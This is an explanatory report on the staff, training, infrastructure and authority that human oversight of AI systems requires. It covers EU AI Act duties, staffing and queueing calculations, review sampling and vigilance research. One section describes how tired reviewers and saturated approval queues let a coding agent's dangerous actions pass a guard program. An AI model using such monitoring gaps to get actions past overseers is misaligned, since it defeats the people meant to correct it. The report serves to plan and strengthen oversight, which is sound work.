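# The staff, infrastructure and organisational capacity that human oversight of AI systems requires

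## What human oversight of an AI system consists of and what it uses up

Human oversight of an AI system means that an organisation assigns people to monitor the system and step in when its behaviour risks harm. These overseers include radiologists who check what a scan-reading program has flagged, air traffic supervisors who monitor collision-prediction software, and hiring managers who decide whether to trust automated interview scores. Aviation, nuclear power and factory control have relied on such people for decades. Lawmakers now include the role in general rules for AI, especially the European Union's AI Act, but say little about how many people it requires or what support they need.

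### One definition and three layers

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. By "deliberate" they mean that someone must appoint the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation, so a colleague who spots an error by chance is not providing oversight. They judge effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. A person who watches the screen but prevents no harm therefore adds to wages without making oversight more effective. The least demanding standard is that a person takes over when the system fails. A stricter standard is that the person finds the system's errors, and the strictest is that the person and the system together outperform either one alone.

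Their worked example is a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head CT scans. The tool marks suspect regions, gives a probability and moves urgent scans up the radiologists' list. The task is reading the scan, with or without the tool, and oversight consists of three layers around that task.

In real-time oversight, the reporting radiologist compares the tool's output for each scan with the image, the patient's history and earlier scans, and overrides the output when it is wrong. In systemic oversight, senior radiologists, clinical safety teams and the system's designers use dashboards and audit logs to look for faults that show up only across many scans, such as accuracy that drifts over time or errors that cluster in one group of patients. They can restrict or suspend the tool. In compliance oversight, compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies check the deployment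 against device law, professional standards and contracts, and can order retraining or withdraw certification.

One recurring fault can require work from most of these people. A radiologist corrects a false alarm in a report, and a safety officer sees the same error building up on a dashboard. A governance committee limits the tool to certain patients, while a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports to the vendor. Gaube and colleagues add that these are roles rather than individuals. The radiologist, for example, both uses the tool and oversees it, so oversight and ordinary reporting have to fit into the same hours.

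The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a narrower view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight, because a person can then still act before an output takes effect. That is a reasonable priority, but a budget based on it would leave out the safety team, the committee and the auditors.

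### What sets the overseer to work

At a 2025 research seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished human approval of a system's outputs from monitoring with the power to intervene (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*). She noted that people may check every output, a sample, or only the cases that an affected person contests. For counting staff hours, it helps to divide oversight slightly differently, by whether the overseer is responding to a schedule, an alert from the system, or an output that needs checking.

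In continuous monitoring, a person watches the system and must notice problems unprompted. Ten quiet hours take as much staff time as ten busy ones. An organisation can reduce the staff time per system by raising the operator ratio, the number of systems per overseer on duty, but each system then gets less attention. People also become worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch, which psychologists call the "vigilance decrement", and Gaube and colleagues consider people poorly suited to long passive monitoring for this reason. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver paid to monitor it was watching a television show on a phone. According to the EDPS, US accident investigators also faulted Uber for a design that did too little to ensure the driver's oversight.

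In request-driven oversight, the system runs alone and asks a person for help when it needs it. Staff time is the number of requests multiplied by the handling time per request, plus the time overseers spend waiting, because requests arrive at uneven intervals. If nobody answers, the system needs a safe stop, a state it can enter on its own. This arrangement saves labour only if the system detects when it needs help. The EDPS lists this expectation among the flawed assumptions about oversight, because a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on if its designers gave it no way to hand over. For example, a welfare system ought to pass a case to a person when income records conflict with the claimant's declaration, but its designers have to build that step.

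Output review means checking decisions or products before or after they take effect. The staff time it takes depends on the number of outputs. If a benefits system issues 10,000 decisions a day and a proper check takes three minutes, checking all of them takes 500 hours of work a day, and checking one in twenty takes 25. The time per check varies a good deal with the question. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a photograph shows someone driving, which is quick, with judging whether it shows an offence.

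Sampling lets staff oversee a high volume of decisions, but the EDPS points out its drawbacks. Reviewers usually see a sampled decision after it has taken effect, and errors in cases outside the sample may never be found. The EDPS therefore wants sampling rates to rise where risk is high or the system's confidence is low, which makes the workload harder to predict. Time spent on review also does not guarantee that reviewers exercise judgement. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This could mean that the tool was good or that officers had stopped deciding for themselves, and records of the hours they worked could not distinguish between the two.

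### People, equipment and an organisation able to act

The hospital needs enough overseers, and they must know both brain anatomy and where the tool fails, which is on scans blurred by movement, on patients who have had surgery, and on images from a scanner unlike those it was trained on. Gaube and colleagues describe radiology teams organised by shift and subspecialty, with on-call cover out of hours that may come from an outside firm using a different AI system. Knowing the weaknesses of the hospital's own tool may therefore be of little use to the person on duty at night.

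Training takes overseers away from their shifts. The EDPS says it should cover how the system works, its limits, examples of its failures and how to respond to them, the procedures and tools for regaining control, the purpose of the checking, and criteria for cases with no clear right answer. On the evidence it cites, practice on real failures matters most, because direct exposure to them in training can reduce automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer because a machine gave it. The EDPS also counts stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours among the conditions of oversight. Its counterexample is outsourced content moderation, where workers judge distressing material within seconds, often without mental health support.

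Oversight also needs infrastructure: displays and alerts, logs, a working stop control, communication links, and the computing that these run on. In air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues want the software that predicts flight paths to record the wind estimates, aircraft performance figures and waypoint calculations behind each prediction, in logs that nobody can alter, with tools for replaying an incident. Somebody must store those records and keep the replay tools running for as long as the system operates. Every component can fail. A scan may never reach the AI server, or a dashboard may lag behind events. An automated insulin pump may give no warning because its sensor has lost the signal or its battery is flat, and the wearer's training is then of limited help.

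Organisational capacity, the resource hardest to see on a staff list, covers the authority to halt a system, a way to escalate problems, an incident response team, and enough spare staff to handle incidents without interrupting routine monitoring. Poland's public employment service lacked this capacity when it used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change a classification. But according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Hiring more advisers would have eased the workload but would not have stopped managers from forbidding overrides.

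The people on duty may also lack the authority to stop a faulty system. In Gaube and colleagues' examples, air traffic controllers and their supervisors can disable a malfunctioning system at once and call on technical staff. A reporting radiologist can override or ignore the tool on a given scan, but only senior colleagues in the systemic layer have the authority to suspend it. If a fault affects every scan at three in the morning, one of those colleagues therefore has to be reachable. When they filled in their template for a hiring system, they found the opposite problem, because the system had two designated overseers and each could assume that the other was responsible.

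### What changes when the system keeps running

Sustained operation takes resources that are not apparent in a demonstration or pilot project. A demonstration lasts an afternoon and a pilot perhaps some weeks, with the keenest staff on duty. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so staffing one post around the clock takes more than four people, even before allowing for illness and holidays. Planners call the number of people needed per post, including cover for absences, the coverage factor.

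Countering fatigue and boredom also takes time. The EDPS suggests having a second person confirm critical decisions, and using short "awareness checkpoints" to test whether an overseer is still aware of the situation. It gives the example of X-ray security screening, where software inserts fictitious threats into the images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether they caught them.

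Staff also leave, and the organisation loses some of its familiarity with how a particular system goes wrong. Some turnover may be deliberate. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposals the EDPS summarises, favours term limits or rotation for auditors and review panels so that they do not come to favour the interests of those they check. That independence is worth having, but each rotation requires more training.

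Overseers who stay in the job may get worse at it. When a machine handles the routine cases, people practise less and receive less feedback. Gaube and colleagues see a dilemma in this, because using the AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, and they call for deliberate spending on training to maintain that expertise. The EDPS cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots relied on automated systems they did not understand well enough and could not fly the aircraft properly by hand when those systems failed.

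The volume of work puts a separate strain on oversight. A hospital group can extend an AI tool to five more sites by buying licences, but a new neuroradiologist takes years to train. Demand for oversight can also jump within minutes, often because many systems meet the same problem at once and their requests for help arrive together. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to how many staff are needed. The established method in air traffic control is for supervisors to merge neighbouring sectors of airspace when traffic is light and split them when it builds up, using software that forecasts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead. Splitting a sector works only if a qualified controller is available to take the new half. Gaube and colleagues point out that aircraft cannot be parked or paused in flight. A safe stop is therefore hardly ever possible, and a spare controller has to be available.

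### What the EU's AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act splits oversight duties between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring, education, border control and medical devices.

Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with measures proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. Overseers must be able, as appropriate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

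Remote biometric identification picks people out at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The article also bars the deployer of such a system from taking any action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The deployer therefore needs at least two qualified people available whenever it wants to act on a match. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

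Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Deployers must monitor the system in line with its instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A deployer will find these duties hard to meet if nobody on call can decide to suspend use.

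As of December 2026, neither article applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which has been in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards are published.

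A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the exemption also covers further units of the same unchanged model. A deployment could therefore grow for years without triggering the oversight duties. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies, but the European Union softened it in the same regulation. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level.

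The only headcount in either article is the requirement for two people to verify biometric matches. Neither article sets an operator ratio, a maximum length of watch or a minimum time per review, and Article 26 expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The staffing and time that oversight requires in practice will therefore depend largely on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive trials of whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an overseer has been named, holds a certificate and has a stop button, but finding out whether that person has time to use the button requires a trial, or at least a check of the rota.

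## Calculating how many overseers a system needs

The AI Act leaves deployers to decide how many overseers they employ. They must estimate how many people have to be on duty at any moment, which depends on the AI systems and how often they need attention. They must then estimate how many employees it takes to keep those places filled, which depends on holidays, illness and labour law. This section starts with the second estimate because it is simpler and applies to every kind of oversight.

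### From one post to a payroll

Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week (168 ÷ 40), before allowing for holidays, illness and training. These absences make the real coverage factor higher. Jails have long experience of calculating it because they never close.

Liebert and Miller (2003), in *Staffing Analysis Workbook for Jails*, a manual for the US National Institute of Corrections, calculate staffing in hours rather than shifts. They start with the 2,086 hours a year in a 40-hour contract and subtract the average time staff spend away from work. For one group of employees on their sample form, this is 111 hours of holiday, 179 of time off in return for overtime, 59 of sick leave, 24 of training and 6 of personal leave, which leaves 1,707 hours. A post staffed around the clock needs 8,760 hours of cover a year, so it takes 8,760 ÷ 1,707, or about 5.1, employees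 to fill. This number is the coverage factor, and it rises to almost 5.5 if each employee is available for only 1,600 hours.

Planners often subtract too little time for absences. Liebert and Miller list several that older calculations tended to omit, including long-term disability, family leave, light duties after an injury, jury service and the time it takes to fill a vacancy. They recommend averaging at least three years of records and using the time staff actually took off rather than the allowance in their contracts. Vacancies could be a particular problem in AI oversight. With about five people to a post, one resignation removes about a fifth of the cover, and a hospital may wait a long time for another neuroradiologist.

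Sherwood Forest Hospitals, an English hospital trust, builds 22% into most of its staffing budgets for planned absence, and 25% in some areas, according to its *Roster Management Policy for Agenda for Change (AfC) Staff* (2024). Adding 22% to 4.2 gives 5.1 again. The figure varies more between countries because their laws differ. Soon's *How many people does one 24/7 post need?*, a vendor's comparison of 17 countries for 2026, puts it at 4.47 employees in the United States and 6.15 in France. The comparison counts statutory leave, and US federal law requires no paid holiday, so an American employer that grants holidays will need more than 4.47.

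A reasonable planning figure is 32 productive hours per employee per week, which gives a coverage factor of 5.25, the number of employees needed to keep one post staffed around the clock. Under the AI Act, two people must verify a biometric match before the deployer acts on it. A deployer that wanted to act on matches at any hour would therefore need about 11 employees, if verification was their only job.

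The coverage factor gives the number of employees per post but not the number of posts. Copying a staffing ratio from a similar organisation is an unreliable way to fill this gap. Liebert and Miller devote an appendix to advising jail managers against it, because two jails of the same size can differ in sightlines, types of inmate, services and backup. An operator ratio from another company's AI systems is unreliable for a similar reason. It depends on how often those systems needed help and how long the help took, and both can differ from one system to another.

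### How many systems one person can supervise

Robotics researchers gave the question its best-known formula in 2003. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from "neglect time", which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. They compared it with the effort of each interaction, which for most purposes means the time an operator spends on the robot. "Fan-out", the number of robots one person can operate at once, is then:

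fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a delivery robot can travel for nine minutes on its own and then needs one minute of help. While it travels, the operator has time to help nine others, so the fan-out is ten. If developers double the neglect time to 18 minutes, the fan-out rises to 19. Halving the interaction time to 30 seconds has the same effect, which is why Olsen and Goodrich urged designers to work on the interface as well as the robot.

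At the other extreme, a person who steers a vehicle remotely can hardly neglect it, so the fan-out is close to one. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) still found that 125 remote drivers could do the work of 250 drivers in trucks by switching to another truck during the gaps between trips. Two trucks per person is a modest ratio compared with those possible when vehicles drive themselves and need only occasional help.

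Olsen and Goodrich acknowledged the formula's limits. A company can lengthen neglect time by making its robots slower, without any benefit. Operators step in early when they distrust a robot or see it heading into a dead end before it detects a problem. Most importantly, interaction effort grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. Much of that effort is thinking, which is hard to time, so in *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured the fan-out and how long robots stayed active, and calculated the interaction effort from the two.

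The formula also leaves out waiting. If two robots need help at once, one must wait, and if the operator has not noticed a problem, the robot waits until someone does. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both delays to the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the delivery robot waits one minute on average before its minute of help, the fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5.

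Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays by asking 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, to supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Operators took an average of 82 seconds to deal with a drone, and drones waited in a queue for an average of 35 seconds. When an idle operator had not realised that a drone needed attention, the delay averaged 264 seconds. In the busier sessions, these unnoticed delays accounted for 72% of all waiting.

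Including the delays cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that supported the operator. The smallest reduction came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The largest came with software that warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule, because operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people tested each version, so the percentages are rough, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other settings. But the experiment gives good reason to treat the original formula's result as an upper limit that real operators will not reach, especially in continuous monitoring.

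### Requests that arrive at random

In request-driven oversight, an alert shows the overseer which system needs help. If the alerts work, most of the delay caused by problems going unnoticed should disappear, and the main concern becomes systems queuing for the overseer's attention.

If a company has 1,000 delivery robots, and each asks for help 0.6 times an hour, it gets a request from each robot once every 100 minutes. An overseer needs two minutes to deal with a request, so each robot runs alone for the other 98. The fan-out, or number of robots one overseer can handle, is 98 ÷ 2 + 1 = 50, so 20 overseers should be able to handle all 1,000 robots. Counting the work directly gives the same answer, since 600 requests an hour at two minutes each make 20 hours of work every hour.

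In practice, 20 overseers would not be enough. Requests arrive at uneven intervals, and overseers cannot work ahead during quiet minutes to make up for the backlog that busy ones leave. If the staff have no spare time to clear that backlog, the average wait keeps growing.

The usual tool for working out how many extra people to put on duty is the Erlang C formula, which comes from the study of telephone traffic. Let *a* be the workload, here 20, and *c* the number of people on duty. The probability that a request has to wait is:

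P(wait) = X ÷ (S + X)

Here X is (a^c ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a), and S is the sum of a^k ÷ k! for every whole number k from 0 to c − 1. The average wait, including requests answered immediately, is P(wait) × handling time ÷ (c − a).

With 24 overseers on duty, the probability that a request has to wait is 0.30 and the average wait is 0.30 × 120 ÷ 4, or about 9 seconds. About one request in nine waits longer than half a minute, and one in 25 longer than a minute. The table gives the results for other staffing levels. Utilisation is the share of time on duty that overseers spend handling requests. The last column applies the coverage factor of 5.25 and rounds the result up to whole people.

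| Overseers on duty | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Average wait | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 95% | 76% | 91 seconds | 111 |
| 22 | 91% | 57% | 34 seconds | 116 |
| 24 | 83% | 30% | 9 seconds | 126 |
| 26 | 77% | 14% | 3 seconds | 137 |
| 29 | 69% | 4% | 0.5 seconds | 153 |

The first few overseers above the minimum save far more time than later ones. Increasing the number of overseers from 21 to 24 saves more than 80 seconds per request, while adding two more saves about 6 seconds.

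The gap between the first and last columns is easy to overlook. With 24 people on duty, the company could truthfully advertise 42 robots per overseer while employing one overseer for every eight robots.

Erlang C also requires a steady average, but demand usually varies over the day. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) planned a remote support centre for driverless cars using New York taxi data, in which about 6.1% of miles fall in the busiest hour, compared with 4.2% if they were spread evenly. If the robots followed the same pattern, the busiest hour would bring enough work to keep 29 overseers fully busy, and 24 people could not keep up. The company would have to move staff from the night to the peak, which is easier if it plans in hours of cover, as Liebert and Miller recommend, rather than in fixed shifts.

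Call centres routinely plan with formulas of this kind. *Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 tutorial and review by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, describes the traditional models as very valuable but fundamentally limited. It describes call centre performance as closely tied to the behaviour of customers and employees. The same is probably true of oversight, where overseers may rush when the queue is long.

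A team that can keep up with average demand can still fall behind during a surge. If requests double to 1,200 an hour, the 24 overseers can handle only 720, so the backlog grows by 480 an hour. After one hour, a new request waits 40 minutes. If demand then returns to normal, the team can clear only 120 requests of the backlog an hour, so it needs four more hours to catch up.

This assumes that a system keeps working and makes more requests while it waits for an answer, as a software agent might by starting another task. A robot that stops while it waits makes no further requests, so the backlog levels off, but only once about 400 of the 1,000 robots have stopped.

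### Why pooling works until everything fails at once

The original 24 overseers can look after 1,000 robots because the robots get into difficulty at different times. The company would lose much of this advantage if it divided the robots among ten depots with separate teams. Each depot would have 100 robots and enough work to keep two overseers busy, but it would need four on duty to keep the average wait near 10 seconds, making 40 across the company.

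Pooling also helps as a fleet grows. By a common rule of thumb, the number of extra people required rises with the square root of the workload. At 20 overseers' worth of work, the company has four extra people. With 10,000 robots and 200 overseers' worth of work, it needs about 13, so 213 on duty are enough, rather than the 240 that proportional growth would require. A company can therefore reasonably expect its operator ratio to improve with scale, as long as the requests are independent.

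The work by Daw and colleagues is useful because it drops that condition. In the type of support centre they studied, when a car encounters an uncertain situation, it sends a batch of jobs at once, because software simulates many ways the next few seconds could unfold and gives each one to a different worker. They calculated how many workers the centre would need to keep the chance of running out of capacity to one in 1,000.

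Daw and colleagues' results for American cities show that pooling reduces the number of workers needed per mile driven. Los Angeles drivers cover about 2.1 times as many miles a year as Minneapolis drivers, but the centre for Los Angeles would need only about 1.8 times as many workers. Doubling the batch size, however, exactly doubled the required staff. They conclude that planners who treat batches as simply a higher rate of single requests will always hire too few people.

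The batches in their model are deliberate, but the same mathematics applies when a shared fault makes many robots ask for help together. Suppose the delivery company still receives 600 requests an hour, but in bunches of ten. Its monthly totals would look the same. The formulas that Daw and colleagues use for a centre with unlimited staff also give the same average workload, 20. But the standard deviation, a measure of how far the workload typically strays from the average, rises from 4.5 to 10.5. A team large enough for two standard deviations above the average would therefore grow from 29 to 41.

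In the extreme case, a single event stops every robot at once, as when a power cut in San Francisco stopped many driverless taxis in December 2025. A thousand requests at two minutes each would keep 24 overseers busy for 83 minutes. Clearing them in four minutes would require 500 overseers on duty, and a total staff of 2,625 to keep that many on duty.

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes the same problem on a national scale. It uses an earlier queueing-theory estimate that 19,072 remote drivers could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. If an emergency disabled the automated driving systems, 147,000 requests for help could be made at once, nearly eight for each remote driver.

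Companies are unlikely to pay hundreds of people to wait for such a day. Some will keep extra overseers on call, or build a tool that lets one overseer give the same instruction to many robots. A company that does neither depends on the safe stop, which for the robots in this example must hold for well over an hour. A delivery robot on a wide pavement can probably wait that long, but a car blocking a junction cannot.

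### How many outputs to check

For output review, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the basic limit in one line:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. The benefits system mentioned earlier makes 10,000 decisions a day, which need 500 hours of review. If the office has only 100 hours, it can check a fifth of the decisions properly or spend 36 seconds on each. Either choice makes errors more likely to go undetected. *Flow-by-Flow* also argues that the gap between the review time needed and the time available will tend to widen until review becomes a formality, because training, tools and hiring cannot raise C as fast as AI can raise V. The inequality contains no data, and it is mainly useful for identifying plans that cannot work.

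Most offices in this position will check a sample. If a fraction p of decisions are wrong and the office picks n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system makes an error in one of every 1,000 outputs, overseers must review 2,995 randomly chosen outputs to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one error. Dividing three by the error rate gives a close approximation, in this case 3,000. At three minutes each, 3,000 reviews take 150 hours.

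That assumes reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only half, the office needs about 6,000 reviews and 300 hours for the same 95% chance of finding an error. If it checks one decision in twenty, or 500 a day, those reviews take 12 days, during which the system makes about 120 wrong decisions.

Reviewers also learn little about the error rate from finding one error. Estimating that rate to within about a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, requires finding roughly 100 errors. At one error in 1,000 decisions, that means about 100,000 reviews and 5,000 hours of work, even if reviewers miss nothing. A small review team can therefore discover a rare fault but cannot easily tell whether a recent software update has doubled its rate.

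Offices can check far fewer decisions if they know where errors are likely. If all the errors fall on one group of claimants who make up 1% of cases, and the system gets one in ten of their decisions wrong, the overall error rate is still one in 1,000 and a random sample still needs about 3,000 decisions. A sample drawn only from that group needs 29. This is a strong argument for sampling more heavily where risk is high, as the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends. But offices have to choose the groups before they know which one has the problem, so some purely random checking remains necessary.

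### When reviewers are slow, inexperienced or tired

All of these calculations treat handling time, skill and alertness as fixed, but small changes in them can have large effects. If the average request from the delivery robots takes 10% longer, the wait with 24 overseers rises from 9 seconds to about 38. If it takes 20% longer, requests fill all 24 overseers' time and the backlog never clears. A slightly harder mix of requests could cause such an increase, and the mix may well get harder because developers have good reason to automate the easy requests first.

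Differences in skill use up spare capacity in the same way. Suppose six of the 24 overseers are new and need three minutes per request, while the others need two. The team can then handle 660 requests an hour instead of 720, which halves its margin over normal demand.

Systems with nearly the same accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its tasks and the second 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 tasks. The second system was probably better at identifying the tasks it was about to get wrong. A buyer who compares only accuracy scores could therefore underestimate the staff required.

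Fatigue is harder to include because it depends on the workload. A simple approach is to limit utilisation. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance deteriorated markedly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. The 24 overseers are busy 83% of the time. Staying below 70% takes 29 people on duty and 153 employees, 27 more employees than the waiting time alone would justify. A utilisation limit does not prevent attention from declining during long, quiet watches.

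AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can produce more than people can review, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "oversight saturation". Repeated requests for approval tire reviewers until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills the job requires. An organisation can reach saturation long before any failure is visible.

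*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) quantifies the limits of human oversight with a simulation. A guard program gives each of a coding agent's actions a risk score, allows low-scoring actions and sends the rest to a simulated human reviewer. The reviewer judges perfectly up to a set number of reviews, after which each review lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases.

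When the reviewer could handle 25 reviews before tiring, sending every action for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64% of the actions reduced this to 42%. With a capacity of 50 reviews, full review let 39% through, and the best setting let 22% through. Reviewing less was safer because the reviewer was still fairly alert when the dangerous actions came up.

This is a useful warning to organisations that answer every concern by adding another approval step, but it is weak evidence about real people. Turan chose the fatigue curve, and the main result follows from it, as the paper acknowledges. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers with rest. The high failure rates are partly due to a guard program that handled such difficult cases badly.

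The simulation also has only one reviewer. By Turan's formula, five people with a capacity of 25 reviews each could check all 125 actions without a mistake. An organisation that can afford more reviewers could therefore add them instead of reviewing fewer actions, but it needs to know how many reviews its staff can do before they begin to tire. Turan proposes measuring that in real reviewers as the next step.

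## Experiments and clinical trials on what overseers can handle

Turan's simulation does not show how much work real reviewers can do before they start to miss things. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied the similar question of how attention changes over a long watch. More recent experiments have tested people who supervise several robots or check an AI system's output. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women measured what happened when radiologists used AI to cut their readings by 44%. The laboratory results are mostly discouraging, but the trial had good results, largely because of how it organised the human work.

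### How attention falls during a watch

In 1948, Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of how well people keep watch for long periods. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported its rare double steps. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of such research, reports that people clearly missed more of these double steps after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling staff to stay alert after they miss a fault is therefore unlikely to achieve much.

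According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, and sooner in harder tasks. If real oversight followed the same course, an overseer without interruptions would spend most of an eight-hour shift below their starting level.

A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues provides the main estimate of how much people's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell targets from other events, drops between the start and end of a watch. It combined 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. Klein and Feltmate give the average drop as 0.71, where 1 is a drop as large as the typical random variation in the scores. The drop was 0.72 in the largest group of conditions, in which people had to detect a physical change from a remembered standard at a fast pace,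 and 0.38 when similar signals came slowly.

These averages are a rough guide to AI oversight at best. Most of the conditions used simple sights or sounds, such as a slightly dimmer light, and only about 40 used letters, digits or other symbols. An overseer who reads a benefits decision has a far more complicated task, which may also hold their interest better.

A newer meta-analysis, *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025), covers 68 research reports and more than 10,000 people. Researchers interrupted people during tasks to ask whether their minds were on the work, and collected almost half a million answers. People's minds wandered more as the tasks went on. This is strong evidence about whether people were thinking about the task, but it does not update the 1995 estimate of how much detection declines.

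### Whether overseers are exhausted or bored

Psychologists disagree about why the decline happens, which matters for planning staff rotas. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* divides the theories into two families. Overload theories hold that sustained attention is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource, which would make rest the natural remedy. Underload theories hold that the work is so monotonous that attention drifts, in which case more interesting work or better feedback might help as much as extra staff.

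People find these tasks tiring and stressful, which fits the overload view but was hard for early underload theories to explain. Sensitivity also falls more in harder tasks, and Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2019) cite this as support for the overload view in their study of people operating unmanned aircraft.

The main challenge to that view is that overseers can miss more faults for three reasons that are easy to confuse. They may have become worse at telling faults from normal behaviour, they may now want stronger evidence before raising an alarm, or they may have briefly stopped paying attention. Only the first is a loss of sensitivity. In many experiments, false alarms are close to zero from the start and can barely fall further, so growing caution shows up only as missed targets, which looks like lost sensitivity.

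Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, they added names of animals without four legs to tempt people into false alarms. They compared responses to the targets with responses to the added words and found that people had become more cautious but were no worse at telling the two apart. Klein and Feltmate, who describe the experiment, think Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier research, and they reject the idea that sensitivity never declines.

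The strongest recent experiment, reported in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026), also favours caution and lapses over lost sensitivity as explanations for declining vigilance. In it, 356 people were asked to report when the gap between two small marks exceeded a limit. Pairs appeared 40 times a minute in moving visual noise. McCarley and colleagues chose these conditions because they should cause a loss of sensitivity. Over time, people became more cautious and lapsed more often, but the data were decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. An earlier study had appeared to show such a loss, but a reanalysis traced that result to an unsuitable statistical model.

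Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory explains all the findings. They are probably right, but the recent evidence makes it harder to believe that overseers simply run out of attention. An organisation should therefore be able to catch some of the faults they miss by changing the work, without waiting for staff to rest. It has to address the missed faults whatever causes them.

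### What breaks and feedback achieve

Even short interruptions can reduce the decline in performance during a long watch. In one of the early experiments that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock-like display for double steps while pressing buttons when lights flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer targets and reacted more slowly as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. In another experiment, reactions slowed during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes, and a longer interruption after 40 minutes restored more of the lost speed.

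Breaks of 30 seconds every five minutes take up about a tenth of the watch, so one relief person could in theory cover ten posts. But each handover takes time, and an employer might prefer longer, rarer breaks. Alternating half an hour on watch with half an hour off, as Mackworth's result might suggest, requires two people per post. With the coverage factor of 5.25, that means 10.5 employees per post, unless the people off watch can do other useful work.

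Very short pauses may not be enough to stop performance from declining. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) showed students a new character roughly every second and asked them to press a key whenever it was a zero, which happened one time in six. All the students had a ten-second pause about every minute and a half, but those who received no feedback still got worse at the task.

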